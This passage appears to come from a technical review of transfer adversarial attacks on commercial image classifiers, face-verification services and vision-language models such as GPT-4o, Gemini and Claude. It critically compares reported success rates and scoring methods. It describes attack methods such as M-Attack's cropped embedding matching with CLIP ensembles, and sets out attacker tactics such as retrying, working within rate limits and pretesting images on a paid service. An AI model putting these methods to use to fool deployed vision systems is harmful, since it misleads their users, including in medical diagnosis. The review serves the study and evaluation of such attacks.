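Zhao and colleagues included Google's service in their comparison of transfer attacks. They tested each attack on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and counted any change in the top label as a success. The table compares some of the results, in per cent, with those for two of their local targets.

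| Attack | VGG-19 | ViT | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 72.7 | 21.2 | 55 |
| MI-FGSM | 78.1 | 31.4 | 61 |
| DIM | 99.1 | 36.9 | 65 |
| AA | 64.1 | 26.1 | 67 |
| FIA | 97.1 | 61.8 | 74 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 82.1 | 86 |
| GAPF | 99.6 | 72.5 | 94 |

The generator-based attacks CDA and GAPF did best, though they are also among the most visible. Most of the other attacks are hard to rank because 16 of the 25 scored between 59% and 68%, and the standard error with 100 images is about five points. DIM's lead over PGD shrinks from 26 points on VGG-19 to ten on Google, which could be partly due to chance.

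These rates are much higher than the older study's 23.2%, despite the smaller budget, but the two studies count success differently. If noise makes "Sphere" overtake "Sports" in the baseball picture, the top label changes even though both labels are still correct. This matters when comparing attacks, because AA, which pulls an image's features toward those of another image, fools VGG-19 less often than PGD does but changes Google's top label more often. Measuring how often harmless noise or mild compression changes the top label would provide a baseline for all these figures.

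Targeted attacks have also worked on Google's service. Zeng and colleagues show examples in which it returned the attacker's chosen label, including "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. They selected these pictures as illustrations, so the examples don't give a success rate.

### Other labelling services

Errors on clean images can distort a comparison between services even more than one between laboratory models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports the accuracy of four Chinese services before and after several attacks. The table adds the share of the clean accuracy that each attack removed. All figures are percentages.

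| Service | Clean accuracy | After MI-FGSM | Share lost | After GRA | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3 | 44.8 | 45 | 25.3 | 69 |
| Tencent | 47.0 | 24.7 | 47 | 17.5 | 63 |
| Baidu | 48.5 | 29.7 | 39 | 14.6 | 70 |
| Huawei | 64.3 | 25.0 | 61 | 34.2 | 47 |

MI-FGSM removed almost the same share of correct answers from Tencent and Alibaba, although it would score 75% on Tencent and 55% on Alibaba if every wrong answer counted as a success. The neighbour-averaging attack GRA did much better than MI-FGSM on three services, but on Huawei GRA, NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and RAP all did worse than MI-FGSM. The Huawei result reverses the usual order so sharply that the measurement should be repeated.

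A cleaner test uses only images that the service classifies correctly before the attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) did this with 50 images and a vision transformer as the surrogate. TGR succeeded on 78% of them at both Baidu and Aliyun, about the same as its average on local CNNs and transformers. The paper's own attack, FPR, succeeded on 86% at Baidu (four more images than TGR) and 80% at Aliyun (one more).

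Aliyun's 78% is far above the 6.4% average of 2022. Stronger attacks and surrogates probably explain much of the increase, but the services may have changed too, and the two studies chose their images differently. The samples are also too small to show which new attack is best. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* claims a lead of at least five percentage points on Baidu's service, but five points is only three of the 60 images tested.

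### Faces

Face-verification services compare two pictures and return a score for how likely they are to show the same person. An attacker who wants to impersonate someone has to raise that score for a particular identity, so the task resembles a targeted attack. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) tried this with adversarial patches, which visibly change part of the face instead of slightly changing every pixel. The success rates depended heavily on the surrogates.

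| Service | One surrogate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| iFLYTEK | 6.0 | 19.5 |
| Aliyun | 0.0 | 5.5 |

The paper suggests that Face++ may use an architecture similar to one in the ensemble. This would fit Brau and colleagues' finding that much of an ensemble's success comes from surrogates that resemble the target. An attacker can't know in advance which service's architecture will resemble a surrogate's.

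Other studies of face services, including *Adv-CPG* (2025) and *Flux-Guard* (2026), report average scores instead of success rates. *Adv-CPG*, which alters portraits to protect privacy, reports averages of about 77.5 out of 100 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun. An average doesn't determine how many pictures pass. If a service accepts a match at 80, an average of 77.5 could mean that every picture scored 77.5 and failed, or that half scored 95 and passed while the rest scored 60 and failed.

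### One attempt or many

An attacker who has one attempt at a particular picture can expect at best the published success rate, and only if the attack, budget and definition of success in the test match the attacker's own. The recent tests suggest that an untargeted attack on a labelling service has a good chance of working. Impersonating a chosen person or producing a chosen label is much less reliable.

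Retrying helps most when the attacker doesn't care which picture fools the service. At the 2022 average success rates, an attacker who kept submitting different pictures would need about four on Google and 16 on Aliyun to get one success. The attacker would need fewer by choosing pictures that the surrogate misclassified before alteration, since Mao and colleagues found that these transferred better.

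Repeated attempts on one picture are less predictable because their outcomes are not independent. If the attack always worked on the same 23% of pictures and never on the rest, ten attempts on a picture would succeed no more often than one. The published averages do not show how closely the services match this extreme case.

The attacker can also use the service's responses to refine the adversarial image. *DP-TRAE* (2025) started with a perturbation made on a surrogate and refined it with a limited number of queries. It removed the correct label from Baidu's top three for 92% of 50 images, in many cases before reaching the query limit.

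Services limit how fast customers can send requests, which hinders long searches much more than a few retries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) gives the limit for Microsoft's Azure Face as 20 requests per minute on the free tier and 10 per second by default on paid tiers. Five attempts on each of 100 pictures would take 25 minutes on the free tier. A search with 10,000 queries for one picture would take more than eight hours on the free tier, but about 17 minutes at the default paid rate.

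A website that relies on a commercial service may also give an attacker more attempts than its operators intend. An attacker who can buy access to the same service can test pictures there and submit only a successful one to the website. This works less well if the website resizes its pictures or uses a different threshold.

Some attackers may not need a surrogate. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial services that screen images for unsafe content. Simple transformations, made without gradients or a surrogate, often changed the verdict from unsafe to safe. The paper concludes that customers should not rely on such a service as their only security barrier. Its results also set a baseline for research on transfer attacks, because an optimized perturbation should beat a simple edit that is no more noticeable.

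## Commercial vision-language models

A labelling service returns labels from its own list. A vision-language model such as GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude takes a picture together with a written question and answers in sentences. It usually has three parts: an image encoder f, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector M, which converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model L, which writes the answer. For an image I and a prompt T, the answer is

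$$L(M(f(I)),\,T).$$

Commercial vision-language models have no fixed list of labels, so an attacker cannot simply raise the score of one label. The companies also do not disclose their image encoders. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that fooling the encoder is not enough, because the change in its output also has to pass through the projector and the language model before it affects the answer. Somebody then has to read the answer and decide whether the attack worked.

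### Public encoders as surrogates

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and training brings the embedding of a picture close to that of its caption. An embedding can therefore describe what a picture shows without relying on a list of categories. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of closeness, as it is for gradients.

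An attacker who wants a model to describe a photograph of a dog as a kite can take a picture of a kite, x^tar, and alter the dog photograph to maximize

$$\cos\big(\phi(x^{adv}),\ \phi(x^{tar})\big),$$

where φ is the surrogate's image encoder. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, (0.96, 0.28) for the dog and (0.28, 0.96) for the kite. Their similarity is 0.54. If a perturbation moves the dog photograph's embedding to (0.60, 0.80), its similarity to the kite rises to 0.94, while its similarity to the original photograph falls to 0.80.

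This can work on other models because many of them use CLIP or something like it. The open model LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP ViT-L/14. When Zhang and colleagues used that encoder as the surrogate, their attack made LLaVA describe 55.4% of images wrongly. The rate fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP (another image-text model), and 19.6% with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.

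AttackVLM established this approach in 2023. It compared matching the embedding of a target caption with matching that of a target picture, and the picture worked better. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reran both on LLaVA and got targeted success rates of 27.6% with the caption and 61.0% with the picture. A picture probably helps because it supplies shapes and textures that a caption leaves out.

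Commercial models were harder to fool. Also in 2023, a team led by Yinpeng Dong attacked Google's Bard by combining the ensemble method CWA with SSM's random frequency changes. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack succeeded on 22% of images and that Bard rejected another 5%.

### M-Attack

Li and colleagues looked at why such attacks failed and found that the perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture, with little recognizable detail. In some failures, the commercial model detected something odd but described the picture only as "blurry" or "abstract".

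Their own method, M-Attack, came out in March 2025. At each step it cuts a random piece from the altered image, covering between 50% and 100% of its area, and enlarges the piece to full size. It then moves the piece's embedding toward that of the target picture, averaged over K encoders:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\phi_k(\tau_s(x+\delta)),\ \phi_k(\tau_t(x^{tar}))\big).$$

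Here τ_s is the random crop of the altered image, and τ_t either crops the target image or leaves it whole. The update is an ordinary I-FGSM step. A square crop of at least half the image always includes the centre, so the perturbation builds up there, while areas near the edge are included in fewer steps.

Cropping the altered image was essential to the attack, while cropping the target picture made little difference. Without any cropping, the attack overfit to the surrogates, reaching its highest similarity on them and its lowest success on the commercial models. Cropping seems to serve the same purpose as random resizing in the input diversity method.

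The main test used 100 images, a budget of 16/255, 300 steps and three CLIP encoders, or 900 gradient evaluations per image. Li and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. For the attack success rate, the commercial model described both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success. For the keyword score, they wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked how many appeared in the description of the altered image, accepting words with similar meanings. The table gives the results in per cent.

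| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | A quarter of keywords | Half of keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 54 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | 82 | 53 | 15 |
| o1 | 94 | 83 | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 75 | 53 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81 | 78 | 59 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 31 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 30 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Thinking | 35 | 30 | 20 | 6 |

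The paper's claim of more than 90% applies to the three OpenAI models and to the similarity score. Models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to fool as the others. The researchers suggest this is because they reason only in text, after the same kind of image encoder has processed the picture.

Attacks succeeded far less often with a smaller perturbation budget. Success rates based on the similarity score were 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5 at 8/255, and 26%, 11% and 1% at 4/255.

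The attack's success rate depended on which encoders it used. Leaving out the largest encoder, which was trained on the public LAION dataset, cut the rate from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini. On Claude 3.5, leaving out the encoder with the coarsest patches cut it from 26% to 3%. An attacker who couldn't test on Claude would not have known to include that encoder. The step size used against Claude 3.5 was also the one that had worked best on that model, though this raised the attack's score by only three points.

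### Loose and strict scoring

The instructions to the language model that rated similarity define a score between 0.3 and 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", meaning that the general theme is the same but the descriptions differ. The headline figure therefore counts some answers that miss the target's main subject. Li and colleagues also ran the attack on 1,000 images and reported the percentage that succeeded at several thresholds.

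| Threshold | Meaning of a score just above it | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Related theme | 86.8 | 76.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | Same subject, details missing or different | 61.4 | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 39.9 | 28.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | Same subject, closely related description | 23.4 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | Nearly the same meaning | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

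On the larger set, the success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% even at the loosest threshold, below the claimed rate of more than 90%. The rate is about 40% if success requires GPT-4o to report the target's subject and core meaning.

Chance resemblance explains little of the loose score, since AttackVLM, which hardly affects these models, scored only 2% on GPT-4o under the 0.3 rule. Accidental matches are more common under the loosest keyword rule, where AttackVLM scored 8%. In most of M-Attack's weaker successes, the perturbation moved the description toward the target without fully replacing the original content.

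A stricter threshold can also make a strong attack look better relative to a weaker one. AnyAttack, which trains a network to produce perturbations, scored 41.9% on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3, about half of M-Attack's rate. At 0.5, it scored 8.2%, less than a seventh of M-Attack's rate.

Neither of M-Attack's scores checks whether the original object has disappeared from the description. If the attacker wants a dog described as a cat, "a cat beside a dog" contains the keyword but still reports the dog. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, use a stricter rule for open models. If C is the caption, c_t the target object and c_s the original one, the attack succeeds only when

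$$c_t \in C \quad\text{and}\quad c_s \notin C.$$

This rule needs a good list of synonyms, or a caption that mentions a "puppy" would be counted as not mentioning a dog. Zhao and colleagues also tested the same altered image on four tasks: describing the picture, detecting its objects, naming the object in a marked region, and locating a named object. Their strictest measure requires the attack to work on all four. If the attack succeeded on each task independently 80% of the time, it would succeed on all four only 41% of the time. A user can ask a commercial model anything about a picture, so success on a single prompt may overstate the attacker's control.

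### Several target pictures

A single picture of a kite shows only one kite from one angle, so an attack that imitates it may copy details that matter only to the surrogate. SGHA-Attack, from Wang and colleagues, generates a set of pictures from the target caption with Stable Diffusion and keeps the five with the highest CLIP similarity to the caption. It moves the altered image toward a weighted mixture of the five and also matches features at several middle layers. The weights have little effect at the default setting, because a picture with 0.1 higher similarity to the caption gets only 2% more weight.

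The researchers added these ideas to M-Attack and tested both versions on 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs and unrelated captions. They measured how often the model's answer no longer described the original picture ("fooled") and how often it matched the target caption ("targeted"). The table gives the percentages at 16/255 and 300 steps.

| Model | M-Attack, fooled | M-Attack, targeted | SGHA-Attack, fooled | SGHA-Attack, targeted |
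|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 47 | 97 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 79 | 45 | 89 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 52 | 7 | 67 | 26 |

In a retest, M-Attack's targeted success rate on GPT-4o was about half the 95% reported in its own paper. The two tests used different images and judges, so both results could be correct. The retest's targeted rates on Gemini and Claude are close to the original results at a threshold of 0.5, which suggests that stricter judging accounts for much of the difference.

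SGHA-Attack's gains over M-Attack are too large to be chance, but they are smaller when the attack budget is smaller. With perturbations limited to 8/255 and 100 steps, SGHA-Attack's targeted success rate was 20% on GPT-4o, 8% on Gemini and 3% on Claude, compared with 4%, 3% and 1% for M-Attack.

The same paper shows that an attack's rank on open models may not carry over to commercial ones. On LLaVA, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, AttackVLM reached 61.0% and M-Attack 11.1%. With the same settings but three encoders, M-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 32% of images and AttackVLM on 8%. Matching the whole picture, as AttackVLM does, may be enough unless the target's encoder differs from the surrogate, in which case M-Attack's cropping helps.

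### The grounding-driven attack

Zhang and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong description. Their method gets a one-sentence caption of the image and uses CLIP to find the patches that best support it. It allows larger changes in those patches than elsewhere. The loss pushes the whole image's embedding away from those of the caption and the clean image, and pushes the features of the patches corresponding to each noun phrase away from their original values.

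The argument for using a caption is based on a comparison of attention maps. The 20% of patches that mattered most to LLaVA and the 20% that mattered most to its own encoder had an overlap score of 0.112, where 1 means identical regions. Two random selections of that size would score about 0.111. Patches chosen with the caption scored 0.223, which is better than chance but still a loose match.

The attack's budget complicates comparisons with other methods because the stated limit of 8/255 is an average over the image, not a cap on each pixel. By default, the attack gives every pixel 1.6 levels and uses the caption to allocate the rest. If it divided the rest equally among a quarter of the pixels, each of those pixels could change by 27 levels. Allocating the budget by caption raised success on LLaVA from 48.8% to 55.4%, but some of that gain may come from the larger local changes. The altered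 images still scored well on most measures of visual quality, so the changes are not obviously more visible overall.

The table gives percentage error rates for two commercial models. For captions, a second model compared the description with the clean picture and judged whether it could reasonably apply.

| Task | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, altered | Gemini 2.0, clean | Gemini 2.0, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
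| Describing a photograph | Not reported | 16.6 | Not reported | 12.4 |
| Choosing one of ten categories | 2.2 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 31.8 |
| Answering a question about the picture | 19.4 | 43.0 | 17.2 | 38.0 |

The caption rule favours the model under attack, because a vague but plausible description counts as correct, whereas M-Attack's loose similarity score favours the attacker. Wrongly counted successes can't account for most of the 16.6% success rate, because the weakest attack in the study scored only 3.8% on GPT-4o. Judging errors could still matter, since different judges agreed on about 90% of a sample of captions and the success rates are below 20%.

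Commercial models may resist the attack because their encoders differ from the surrogate, which is the same encoder LLaVA uses. This is at least as likely as the explanation suggested in an earlier version of the paper, that commercial models have better defences, such as input detection or purification. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 increased the grounding-driven attack's success rate on GPT-4o to only about 20%, while M-Attack, which uses three encoders and random crops, fooled the same model on 87% of images in the SGHA-Attack tests. The images and judges differed, but the gap is wide enough that the choice of encoders and transformations probably matters more than where the perturbation is placed.

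Zhang and colleagues tried a stronger version, with input diversity and an ensemble of CLIP encoders, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the newer GPT-5.4. They always added the two together, so the tests don't show how much each contributed. The earlier version of the paper also gives success rates of 25.2% on GPT-4o and 18.2% on Gemini. If these come from the strengthened attack, the two additions together raised the success rate by about nine percentage points on GPT-4o and five or six on Gemini.

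Ordinary image processing can make the attack much less effective. JPEG compression cut the basic attack's success rate from 16.6% to 8.4% on GPT-4o and from 12.4% to 8.8% on Gemini. DiffPure reduced the success rate less on both models.

The researchers also attacked GPT-4.1 with 100 altered chest X-rays, split evenly among normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and other lung opacity. GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of them, while random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. Without GPT-4.1's error rate on the unaltered X-rays, readers cannot tell how many of those mistakes the attack caused.
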